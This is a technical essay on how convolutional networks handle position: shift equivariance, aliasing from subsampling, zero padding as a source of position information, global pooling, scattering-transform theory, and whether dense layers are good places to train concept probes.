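# Position and Abstraction in Deep Convolutional Layers, and When Dense-Layer Activations Can Be Probed

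## The parts of a convolutional network and the claim made about them

A convolutional neural network, used mostly on images, has convolutional layers that apply the same small set of weights at every location of their input. Engineers train such networks to classify photographs, outline objects and read medical scans. According to a common account, the early layers respond to edges and contrast, the late ones respond to parts of objects, and most information about where things are in the picture is gone by the end of the convolutional layers. This seems to imply that anyone who wants to know whether a network represents a human concept should look in the dense layers, which come after the convolutional ones.

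### From pixels to the last feature maps

A colour photograph enters the network as an array of height × width × channels, with one channel each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). For example, a small classifier that sorts colour images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten categories has an input of shape 32 × 32 × 3.

The first convolutional layer has 16 filters, each a block of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. The layer slides a filter across the image and at each stop multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. For filter *k*, the output at row *i* and column *j* is

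$$y_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

where *c* runs over the input channels and (*u*, *v*) over the cells of the filter. The weights *w* do not depend on *i* or *j*, so a filter that matches a vertical edge in one corner matches it in every other place too. The grid of outputs that one filter gives across all positions is a feature map, or channel. At the border the filter would hang over the edge, so the layer first surrounds the image with a ring of zeros. This zero padding keeps the maps at full size, and because a filter can respond to the ring itself, it also makes the borders detectable. Sixteen filters give an output of 32 × 32 × 16.

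The ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the shape unchanged. Next, 2 × 2 max pooling keeps the largest value in each block of four neighbours, which halves the height and width and gives 16 × 16 × 16. Some networks get the same reduction from a stride of two, which moves the filter two cells at a time. Both methods sample the input on a coarser grid. Shifting the picture by one pixel moves it relative to that grid and can change the sampled values, an effect called aliasing.

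The small network repeats the sequence twice. A second convolution with 32 filters, followed by ReLU and pooling, gives 8 × 8 × 32, and a third with 64 filters gives 4 × 4 × 64. Each filter spans all of its input maps, so a second-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 16 weights and responds to combinations of first-layer features. A unit is a single number in a layer's output, and its receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. The receptive field measures 3 × 3 pixels after the first convolution and 22 × 22 after the last pooling step. Much of the common account's plausibility comes from this growth, because detecting a wheel takes more than nine pixels, and 484 may be enough.

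### From feature maps to a category

The last feature maps hold 1,024 numbers, still arranged on a 4 × 4 grid, and the classifier turns them into ten scores.

The older design flattens them into one long vector of all channels at all positions, so each position keeps its own entries. A dense (or fully connected) layer then takes that vector, and each of its units has a separate weight for every input. With 128 units the dense layer has 131,072 weights, more than five times as many as the three convolutional layers together. A second dense layer produces the ten scores. One can also describe the first dense layer as a convolution whose receptive field covers the entire feature map, a reformulation that *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) attributes to networks for semantic segmentation (the labelling of every pixel). In the small example each dense unit is then a filter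 of 4 × 4 × 64 weights that fits in only one position. It has separate weights for channel 7 in the top left corner and channel 7 in the bottom right.

The newer design uses global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions. This reduces the 4 × 4 × 64 array to 64 numbers, which a single classifier layer with 640 weights turns into class scores.

Well-known networks follow one design or the other:

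| | Small example | AlexNet (2012) | VGG-16 (2014) | ResNet-50 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Last feature maps, after any pooling | 4 × 4 × 64 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 7 × 7 × 512 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 |
| Next step | Flattening (1,024) or averaging (64) | Flattening (9,216) | Flattening (25,088) | Averaging (2,048) |
| Units in the dense layers | 128 and 10, or 10 alone | 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 | 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 | 1,000 |

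AlexNet has five convolutional layers, called conv1 to conv5, and three dense layers, called fc6, fc7 and fc8. conv5 outputs 13 × 13 × 256 numbers, over 43,000, and *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* (2014) points out that fc6 has to compress them into 4,096.

Advice about "the dense layers" therefore fits AlexNet and VGG better than it fits ResNet-50, whose only dense layer produces the category scores. A researcher who wants a vector from late in ResNet-50 can take the 2,048 averages or the 1,000 scores, but neither corresponds to fc6.

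### Equivariance and invariance

Two terms describe what a shift of the input does to a layer's output, and informal accounts often blur them. Write $T_t x$ for the image *x* shifted by *t* pixels. A mapping *f* is equivariant to shifts if

$$f(T_t x) = T_t f(x)$$

so that shifting the input shifts the feature map by a corresponding amount (a smaller number of cells, if the map is coarser than the image). A mapping *g* has position invariance if

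$$g(T_t x) = g(x)$$

so that shifting the input leaves the representation unchanged. If a cup slides from the left of the picture to the right, an equivariant feature map has its peak on the left before and on the right after. An invariant representation consists of the same numbers both times.

Convolutional layers without stride or dilation (gaps between the cells of a filter) are a source of equivariance (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025, *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*). An equivariant map shows where the cup is, so it keeps the cup's position instead of discarding it. Any invariance has to come from elsewhere in the network.

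### What a concept detector takes in and gives out

A concept detector, or probe, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a human-defined concept from a network's activations, the values its units take for a given image. The network itself stays as it was. The researcher collects images with and without the concept (stripes, say), runs them through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer and fits the detector to the labels. For an activation vector *a* a linear detector computes

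$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The input is a list of activations, 128 of them for the first dense layer of the small example, and the output is one score for the presence of the concept. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, fit *w* and *b* by minimising the squared difference between *p* and the label, with a penalty on the size of the weights. For concepts that come in degrees they leave out σ.

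The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups of activations, and researchers take it to point in the direction of the concept. Been Kim and her co-workers named it the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) treats a detector that separates held-out examples well as evidence that the network has learned the concept.

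Detectors can be nonlinear. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) map a network's internal state to the concepts of an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. They train mapping networks to do this, some with a single neuron and others with three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons.

Information is decodable if a trained classifier can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Anyone training such a classifier, or probe, on convolutional feature maps must choose how to treat position. A position-sensitive probe has a separate weight for each channel at each position, for a total of 1,024 on the last feature maps of the small example. A translation-invariant probe has one weight per channel, shared across all positions, for a total of 64. This choice does not arise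 on a dense layer because its activations have no row or column. They can still depend on position, and the layer's learned weights determine whether they do.

### Where the hierarchical account comes from

The idea that vision works in stages is older than convolutional networks. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell fires for an edge or bar of one orientation in one place, while a complex cell also responds to one orientation but keeps firing when the edge moves a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond to the same orientation at neighbouring positions.

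Kunihiko Fukushima implemented this idea in his 1980 neocognitron. It alternates layers of S-cells, which detect a feature at a position, with layers of C-cells, which respond if any of a cluster of nearby S-cells has detected that feature. Later layers repeat the arrangement on the output of earlier ones. Fukushima's title describes the network's pattern recognition as "unaffected by shift in position". Complexity and tolerance of position therefore grow together in this design, and people have since tended to treat them as one thing.

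Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the shared weights and the alternation, and from 1989 they trained such networks to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error at the output. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used the same approach on a far larger scale and won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In the following years, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of AlexNet's features that became the standard reference for the progression from edges to objects.

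Kharyuk and colleagues still draw the biological parallel, comparing the local connections of a convolutional layer with those of the visual pathway, and the growing complexity of features in deeper layers with the areas beyond the primary visual cortex. The parallel is sound as an account of where the architecture came from, but weaker as evidence about any particular trained network. Training determines what each filter responds to, and nobody assigns edges to one layer and faces to another, so one has to examine the trained filters to find out.

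### Three propositions

The common account and the advice about dense layers contain three claims, which need separate names because people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

1. The abstraction claim: features become more abstract with depth, from edges and contrast to parts of objects.
2. The position claim: features become independent of position, so that little information about location remains at the end of the convolutional layers.
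3. The probing claim: dense layers are therefore a good place to train concept detectors.

How abstract a feature is does not determine whether it depends on position. A unit that responds only to a face in the upper left of the image is abstract but tied to a position. The average redness of the whole image is a very primitive feature, yet it stays the same wherever the red object is. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) accepts the progression from edges to category-specific features and hypothesizes that the same feature maps implicitly encode position.

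Even if both claims hold, the probing claim does not follow, because a detector can find a concept in a layer only if the concept is present there. Suppose the small classifier's ten categories are kinds of animal and the concept is "wears a collar". Training does not require the network to distinguish collars from bare necks, so its dense layers could be abstract and perfectly position-invariant but useless for detecting collars. A layer that gave the same output for every image would also be position-invariant. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found a similar case in three networks that classify drawings of trains. They could not extract the concept of an open-roofed car, which was irrelevant to all three tasks, from any of the networks.

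The detector must also respond to the concept itself, and high accuracy does not show that it does. If most of the photographs with collars show dogs on sofas, a detector can score well by picking up sofas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts this among the main challenges for the method, since probes detect correlations in hidden activations and researchers would like to find causal variables. Hammersborg and Strümke add that success does not guarantee that the layer builds the concept from the information the researcher used to define it. For example, a detector for collars might rely on a tag or a lead.

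The position claim also doesn't have to be true for a detector to work well. Someone with enough labelled examples at every location can train a position-sensitive probe on the last feature maps, and a translation-invariant probe ignores the arrangement of activations within each map by construction. Invariance in the network itself would reduce the number of labelled examples needed, because examples from one part of the image would serve for all the others. But it would hurt detection of a concept such as "the car is in the left lane", which depends on position.

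### Who argues from position

Researchers who train on or interpret dense layers tend to cite abstraction rather than position, when they give a reason for their choice. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) chose the dense layer because higher-level features better matched their vocabulary of concepts. Earlier work had found lines, textures and colours in early layers, and faces, boxes and roads near the output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also take activations from the dense part of their networks without appealing to position.

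The positional argument appears mainly in work on object detection and image features. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) state it most explicitly, in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, as an assumption that others make. They study dense layers because these "are often assumed to be more geometrically invariant" than convolutional feature maps, though their own experiments count against full invariance. For the assumption they cite *R-CNN minus R* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015), which describes a detector that names objects and draws boxes around them. The detector starts from the same list of candidate boxes for every image. Its dense layers decide what a box contains, and a regressor on the convolutional features corrects the box's position. Lenc and Vedaldi call the dense layers geometrically invariant and the convolutional layers geometry-sensitive.

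Their account is hard to reconcile with the usual position claim. If the convolutional features can correct a box, they still contain the object's location, and Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the convolutional layers of standard networks contain enough information to localise objects. Any loss must then happen in the dense layers. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) also says that convolutional layers have a remarkable ability to localise objects, and that this ability weakens in the dense layers.

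Other statements are weaker than they sound. According to *What Happened to My Dog in That Network* (2015), AlexNet's dense layers lack the spatial layout that its convolutional layers retain. That is true of the format, because a list of 4,096 numbers has no rows or columns, but the list can still carry information about location. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) states that, in principle, dense layers need not preserve any information about where objects are, which leaves open whether they do. *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* describes the "what" and the "where" as merged in the first dense layer, but reports that linear regressors can predict the locations of object parts from that layer.

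None of these works goes on to recommend dense layers for concept detectors on the ground that position has disappeared. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) comes closest. It presents a method that looks for concepts by grouping images with similar activations, and argues that spatial information can confound this search, since an animal is still an animal whether it appears at the top or bottom of a picture. The method addresses this by reducing each feature map in the convolutional layer to a few statistics, such as its maximum or mean, rather than by moving to a dense layer.

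## What convolution and pooling guarantee about position

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. If the image has no borders and the layer skips no positions, this guarantees that the layer's feature maps shift with the image. The average of a map over all positions then stays the same when the image shifts. Ordinary classifiers break these conditions because they pool with a stride of two, pad their borders with zeros and, in the older design, flatten their last maps instead of averaging them. Rows and columns behave alike, so a single row of cells is enough to show what happens in each case.

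### Two proofs for an image without borders

Suppose the image continues forever in every direction, or wraps round so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. Shifting it by $t_1$ rows and $t_2$ columns puts the old value $x_c(i-t_1,\,j-t_2)$ at position (*i*, *j*). With stride 1, filter *k* then gives

$$b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u-t_1,\,j+v-t_2) = y_k(i-t_1,\,j-t_2)$$

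The left side is the ordinary convolution formula at position $(i-t_1,\,j-t_2)$, so the new feature map is the old one moved by *t*. This property is called equivariance, and it requires that the weights *w* not depend on *i* or *j*. If every position had its own weights, the shift would pair the same pixels with different weights and the two sides would differ.

ReLU preserves equivariance because it treats each entry separately. Taking the maximum over a small window at every position also preserves it. A stack of equivariant steps is equivariant too, so depth alone does not remove equivariance. After a hundred stride-1 layers on a borderless image, the feature maps still move pixel for pixel with the input. The proof covers only shifts by whole pixels, a restriction reflected in the title of *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022).

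Global average pooling turns this equivariance into invariance. For a map with *N* positions,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} y_k(p-t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} y_k(q)$$

because the shift only changes the order in which the same numbers enter the sum. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, call this observation trivial but draw a strong conclusion from it. A network with a stride of one throughout, followed by global pooling, gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the pattern looks like nothing in the training set. They call such a system fully translation invariant. A partially invariant system has this property only for patterns similar to those it met in training.

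The proof concerns a shift of the whole image. For images whose regions move separately, Azulay and Weiss state that the average is guaranteed to stay the same only if everything inside the relevant receptive fields moves together. If a cup slides along a stationary table, a unit whose receptive field includes both the cup and the edge of the table can respond differently as the gap between them changes. Global pooling can therefore preserve information about relative position, and the amount depends on the size of the receptive fields.

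### The size of a receptive field

Let $k_l$ be the width of the filter or pooling window in layer *l* and $s_l$ its stride. Starting from $r_0 = 1$, a single pixel, the width of the receptive field follows

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the map that enters layer *l*. A window of $k_l$ cells spans $k_l - 1$ such distances, and the outermost cells bring their own receptive fields with them. For the small classifier with three convolutions and three poolings, the recursion gives:

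| Layer | Width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 + 1 × 2 = 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 |
| Pooling 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 + 1 × 4 = 22 |

Neighbouring units on the final grid are eight pixels apart. If the pixel columns are numbered 0 to 31, the four columns of units cover pixels −7 to 14, 1 to 22, 9 to 30 and 17 to 38.

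A large receptive field does not make a unit independent of position. Nothing in the right half of the image can affect a unit in the leftmost column, so the last grid still has a coarse spatial layout. Depending on the weights, a unit may respond to a wheel anywhere in its 22-pixel receptive field or only in one corner. The negative numbers are positions in the padding outside the image. Twelve of the sixteen receptive fields extend into the padding, and only the four central ones lie entirely inside the image.

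### How subsampling breaks the guarantee

Take a feature map with one strong response next to a weak one, and apply max pooling with a width and stride of 2:

| Shift | Feature map | After max pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 3, 0, 0] | 0.75 |
| 1 | [0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 3, 1, 0] | 1.0 |
| 2 | [0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 3, 0] | 0.75 |

At shift 0 the 3 and the 1 share a pooling window, so max pooling drops the 1, but at shift 1 they fall into separate windows and it keeps both. The pooled map therefore changes in a way that isn't just a move, so pooling is neither invariant nor equivariant to this shift. Global average pooling afterwards doesn't restore invariance, because the average changes too. At shift 2 the pooled map is the original moved by one cell, and the average returns to 0.75.

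Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, traces the problem to subsampling by splitting max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum of each pair of neighbours at every position, which gives [0, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], and this map shifts with the input. The second, subsampling, keeps every second entry. The kept entries add up to 3 and the dropped entries to 4, and shifting the input by one swaps the two groups. Strided convolution has the same problem because it is equivalent to a stride-1 convolution followed by subsampling. In Zhang's own example, [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] pools to [0, 1, 0, 1] and its shifted version pools to [1, 1, 1, 1], which doubles the average.

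The architecture still guarantees exact equivariance for shifts that are multiples of the total stride, which Zhang calls periodic equivariance. The period doubles each time the network halves the map. It is 8 for the small classifier, so the guarantee covers one in 64 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. VGG-16 halves its maps five times, which gives a period of 32 and covers one in 1,024. For a later network, InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss give a period of 60, which covers one in 3,600. How much the output changes for all other shifts depends on the trained weights and can be measured only by experiments that shift the image.

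According to the sampling theorem, subsampling is harmless if it leaves at least two samples for each cycle of the signal's fastest component, because the signal can then be rebuilt from its samples. If the samples are sparser than that, components that are too fast appear as slower ones, just as a wagon wheel in a film can appear to turn backwards. This effect is called aliasing, and its result changes with the signal's position relative to the sampling grid.

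Azulay and Weiss connect the theorem to global pooling. They call a feature map *r* shiftable if its values everywhere follow from the values at the sampled positions $x_i$ by linear interpolation with some fixed function *B*:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

Summing over all *x* gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i) = K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where *K* is the same for every sample. The sum over the coarse grid is therefore a fixed fraction of the sum over the full map, which a shift cannot change. Global pooling is still invariant in this case, even though the individual entries change.

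Whether a map is shiftable depends on how sharply its channel responds. Azulay and Weiss consider a part detector that fires only when the part is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. With a stride of two, it fires for parts on even pixels but misses those on odd pixels. A detector with a broader response produces a shiftable map. So the channels that locate a part most precisely have the least stable averages after subsampling.

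### Repairing the pooling layer

Zhang's remedy is to blur the map after taking the maximum and before subsampling. Blurring [0, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives [0.75, 2.25, 2.5, 1.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0]. Keeping every second entry then gives [0.75, 2.5, 0.25, 0], or [0, 2.25, 1.25, 0] if the input moves by one position. The two subsampled maps still differ, but both now average 0.875.

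The next layer can undo this. If it subtracts 2 from every entry and applies ReLU, the two maps become [0, 0.5, 0, 0] and [0, 0.25, 0, 0], and one average is twice the other. Azulay and Weiss give a more extreme example. They blur a single 1 with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and sample every second position, which gives (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0) depending on where the 1 started. Both add up to 8, but subtracting 5 and applying ReLU turns the first into all zeros and the second into (0, 1, 0, 0). (Their table prints 6 instead of 1, which does not fit the subtraction.)

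Blurring a feature map before subsampling does not prevent the aliasing that later ReLUs cause. The layers after a subsampling step are equivalent to dilated versions of themselves applied to the full-resolution map, with the subsampling moved to the end. In this equivalent network, ReLU's sharp cutoff comes after the blur and adds high frequencies that the coarse grid cannot represent.

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) objects that Zhang's blur is not strictly equivariant in theory, even before any later layer, and instead downsamples the map's Fourier transform. This resolves the objection to the blur but not the one about ReLU, because Azulay and Weiss construct a similar failure with an ideal low-pass filter.

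Another approach chooses the sampling grid based on the content of the map. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, describe one such method, Adaptive Polyphase Sampling by Chaman and Dokmanić, which keeps whichever set of samples has the most energy. In the running example, the candidates at shift 0 are (0, 3, 0, 0), with a sum of squares of 9, and (3, 1, 0, 0), with 10, so the method keeps the second. It keeps the same 3 and 1 after any shift, so the average is always 1.0, and this remains true after a later ReLU because the shift only moves the map. Singh and colleagues propose describing each map by smooth functions centred on its maximum, and they prove that the result does not change under wrap-around shifts. Real photographs do not wrap round when the camera moves, because new content enters on one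 side and old content leaves on the other, and no choice of grid can make up for that.

### Flattening and dense layers

If we flatten the three pooled maps from the first example instead of averaging them, and feed each one to a dense unit with weights (0, 1, 0, 0), one per position, the unit outputs 3 for [0, 3, 0, 0], 3 for [0, 3, 1, 0] and 0 for [0, 0, 3, 0]. The two-cell shift that left the average at 0.75 changes this unit's output from 3 to 0.

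Could a dense unit be invariant by construction? Before its ReLU, the unit computes

$$z = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{p} w_c(p)\,a_c(p)$$

where $a_c(p)$ is the activation of channel *c* at position *p*. Consider a map that is zero except for a single 1 in channel *c* at position *p*. The unit outputs $b + w_c(p)$. If the output must stay the same wherever the 1 moves, $w_c(p)$ has to be equal at all positions, and then *z* depends only on the channel averages. A linear unit that is invariant for every possible map is therefore just global average pooling with one weight per channel.

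Training does not have to satisfy that strict condition, because it only has to deal with the maps that real images produce. Suppose one unit in the first dense layer outputs the value of the second cell, and another outputs the amount by which the third cell exceeds the second, or zero if it does not. For the three pooled maps, these two units output (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). A unit in the next dense layer that adds them outputs 3 each time, which removes the effect of aliasing even though the first dense layer's outputs depend on position. But if the response moves to the fourth cell, giving [0, 0, 0, 3], the sum drops to 0, because neither first-layer unit gives that cell any weight.

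Training makes such gaps likely. Backpropagation changes the weight $w_c(p)$ in proportion to $a_c(p)$. If the wheel channel never fires in the top row during training, the data never change the weights for wheels there, so those weights stay near their random starting values, or shrink if the training penalises large weights. A convolutional filter avoids this problem because it applies the same weights everywhere, so a wheel in any position trains them. Any invariance in a dense layer is therefore partial in Azulay and Weiss's sense, because the layer has learned to treat only certain patterns in certain places alike.

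Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, attribute most of VGG-16's positional sensitivity to flattening, and replace its dense layers with global average pooling and a single classifier layer. They call the result translation-invariant "by construction", which is too strong for a network that still subsamples. In their own tests on handwritten digits, accuracy rises and falls with a period equal to the pooling width.

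### How padding marks the borders

Both proofs assumed an image without borders. Take a completely uniform row of six ones, which contains no information about position, and filter it with [1, 1, 1] after adding a zero at each end:

$$[1,1,1,1,1,1] \;\to\; [2,3,3,3,3,2] \;\to\; [5,8,9,9,8,5]$$

After the first pass, the outer cells are 2, the sum of two ones and a zero, and the inner cells are 3, the sum of three ones. After the second pass, the outer cells are 5, the cells next to them are 8, and the rest are 9, so each value corresponds to one distance from the nearest border. On a row that wraps round, every cell would be 3 after one pass and 9 after two.

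With a filter of width 3, the effect of padding spreads inwards by one cell per layer. Each cell corresponds to more input pixels after pooling, so the effect then spreads faster, at two pixels per layer once the grid has been halved and four once it has been halved twice. This is why so few units on the small classifier's last grid are unaffected by the padding.

The filter [1, 1, 1] is symmetric, so its output gives the distance to a border without distinguishing left from right. A filter that copies the left neighbour does distinguish them. Applied repeatedly, it turns six ones into [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], then [0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1], then [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1]. The input does not have to be uniform, because a channel with zero weights and a constant of 1 outputs a row of ones for any image. A few layers with constants and zero padding can therefore mark the right half of any image, regardless of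 its content.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) traces the first mention of zero padding's effect to a footnote in Gatys and co-workers' 2015 paper on generating textures. Later work identified the padding as a significant cause of the position information in feature maps.

Changing the padding does not restore the proofs. If the layer fills the border with a mirror image or with copies of the outermost pixels, a uniform image stays uniform, but an object at the edge sits beside its own reflection or copies of its outermost pixels. If the layer uses no padding, fewer windows cover the pixels near the edge. For example, six cells and the filter [1, 1, 1] give four outputs. A single 1 contributes to one output if it is in the first cell, two if it is in the second and three if it is in the third, so the average output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75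 as the 1 moves inwards.

### Position after global pooling

Global average pooling deletes the rows and columns of a map, and it seems to follow that nothing about position can be left. The padding mechanism shows why this is wrong. Let *o* be a map that contains a 1 where an object is and zeros elsewhere, and let *e* = [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1] be the map of the right half from above. A later convolutional layer can combine them into two channels:

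$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(o - e), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(o + e - 1)$$

If the object is in the second cell, *L* contains a single 1 and *R* is zero everywhere. If it is in the fifth cell, the reverse is true. Averaging each map gives (1/6, 0) for the object on the left and (0, 1/6) for the same object on the right. Averaging removes the location of the 1 within a map, but which channel is nonzero still shows the object's side. This does not contradict the proof of invariance, which applies only to equivariant maps, because *L* and *R* are not equivariant.

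A classifier that gives both channels the same weight responds equally to the object on either side. A network's output can therefore ignore position even when the vector just before it contains position information. Using one weight per channel does not prevent a concept detector from depending on position. A translation-invariant probe trained on pictures with the object mostly on the left can put its weight on *L* and miss the object on the right.

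The construction shows that a network can store position in this way, but not that trained networks do. Islam and colleagues found that networks trained to report an object's location can do it without error after global average pooling, whether the padding consists of zeros, reflected values or copied values. They also identified channels in a network for labeling street scenes that respond more strongly to pedestrians on the left or on the right. Decoding experiments are needed to measure how much position information remains in classifiers not trained to report it.

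### Mallat's scattering transform

The proofs described so far are about exact invariance, which ordinary networks do not have. Other mathematical work deals with approximate invariance and with stability when an image deforms slightly, as a handwritten 5 does from one writer to the next.

*Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) begins with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. The strength of each wave does not change when the image shifts, but stretching the image by a small fraction *s* moves a wave of frequency ξ to (1 − *s*)ξ. A 1% stretch moves a frequency of 10 to 9.9 and a frequency of 1,000 to 990. Fine detail has high frequencies, so even a tiny stretch can move its energy to a quite different frequency and give two nearly identical images very different descriptions.

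To exclude this, Mallat requires the change in the description Φ to be proportional to the deformation. Let τ(*x*) be the distance by which the deformation moves the point *x*, and let $L_\tau f$ be the deformed version of the image *f*. The condition is

$$\|\Phi(f) - \Phi(L_\tau f)\| \le C\,\|f\|\left(\sup_x|\nabla\tau(x)| + \sup_x|H\tau(x)|\right)$$

where ∇τ measures how quickly the displacement changes from place to place and *H*τ measures how quickly that rate changes. A pure shift moves every point equally, so both terms are zero and the description must not change at all.

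The scattering transform meets these demands with fixed filters. It convolves the image with wavelets of many sizes and orientations. A wavelet is a short wave whose positive and negative parts cancel, so averaging its response over the image would give zero. The transform therefore takes the modulus of the response (its size without sign or phase) before averaging. Averaging loses the fine variation in the modulus, so a second round of wavelets, moduli and averages recovers part of it, and further rounds follow. Mallat notes that one can read this cascade as a convolutional network.

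In practice the averaging covers a window whose width grows as $2^J$. For the windowed transform, Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, restate Mallat's bound as

$$C\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty + J\|D\tau\|_\infty + \|D^2\tau\|_\infty\right)\|f\|_{H_W}$$

Here $D\tau$ and $D^2\tau$ are the first and second derivatives of the displacement, and the last factor is a norm for the class of signals that the theorem covers. For images, the theorem requires that no first derivative exceed 1/4. For a pure shift, only the first term remains. It halves each time the window doubles, so the description becomes fully invariant as the window grows without limit. However, the middle term grows with *J*, and Wiatowski and Bölcskei point out that the bound goes to infinity in this same limit. This is a weakness of the bound,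 but not necessarily of the transform. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) builds a different kind of invariant and proves a bound of the same type without the second-derivative term.

Trained classifiers resemble the scattering transform only in outline. Their filters are learned from data and need not be wavelets, they use ReLU instead of the modulus, and they subsample, which the scattering transform in the theorem does not do. The theorem shows that convolution, a nonlinearity and averaging can produce stable invariance, but it gives no reason to expect that invariance in AlexNet.

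### A theorem for general filters

Wiatowski and Bölcskei come closer to real networks. Their theory allows arbitrary filters, including learned ones, which may differ from layer to layer, and common nonlinearities such as ReLU and the sigmoid. It also includes pooling by subsampling or averaging, with a factor $S_n$ in layer *n*. The features of layer *n*, written $\Phi^n$, are its maps after one more filter, which in most applications smooths them. Their theorem has two parts:

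$$\Phi^n(T_t f) = T_{t/(S_1\cdots S_n)}\,\Phi^n(f)$$

$$\|\Phi^n(T_t f) - \Phi^n(f)\| \le \frac{2\pi |t| K}{S_1\cdots S_n}\,\|f\|$$

The equation means that shifting the image shifts the features by a smaller amount. The inequality bounds the resulting change in the features, and this bound shrinks as the product of the pooling factors grows. The constant *K* limits how much fine detail the extra filter lets through. With three poolings by a factor of 2, an eight-pixel shift moves the features by one cell, and the bound is an eighth of what it would be without pooling. Without pooling, the features move as far as the image does at every depth, so Wiatowski and Bölcskei conclude that pooling is necessary for invariance to grow with depth.

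This is the best mathematical support for the position claim, but it doesn't fully establish it. The equation describes equivariance on a shrinking scale, so the features still shift with the input, even if only by a tenth of a cell. The inequality compares the change in the features with the magnitude of the input image. If the feature values get smaller with depth, a tiny change can still be large relative to them, and a probe can scale it up. The theorem limits how strongly features react to a shift, but not how well a trained classifier could decode it. Wiatowski and Bölcskei remark that layers nearer the input are more relevant for tasks where position is the answer, such as finding the corners of a face, because their features follow the shift more closely.

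Ordinary classifiers also fall outside the assumptions in several ways:

- The theorem excludes max pooling, which AlexNet and VGG-16 use throughout.
- It models subsampling as shrinking a continuous signal, so no samples disappear and no aliasing occurs. In the running example a shift by one cell would become a shift by half a cell and leave the average alone, whereas real max pooling changed it from 0.75 to 1.0.
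- The signals extend over an infinite plane, so there is no padding.
- The nonlinearity must turn a zero map into a zero map. A ReLU layer with a positive constant does not, and such constants were an ingredient in the map of the right half.
- No layer may amplify its input, taking filters, nonlinearity and pooling together.

Wiatowski and Bölcskei consider the last condition easy to meet by rescaling the filters. Ordinary training does not impose it, and without it the gains of successive layers can exceed the reduction from dividing by the pooling factors. Rescaling the filters after training shrinks the features and their changes by the same factor, so the ratio that matters for probing does not change.

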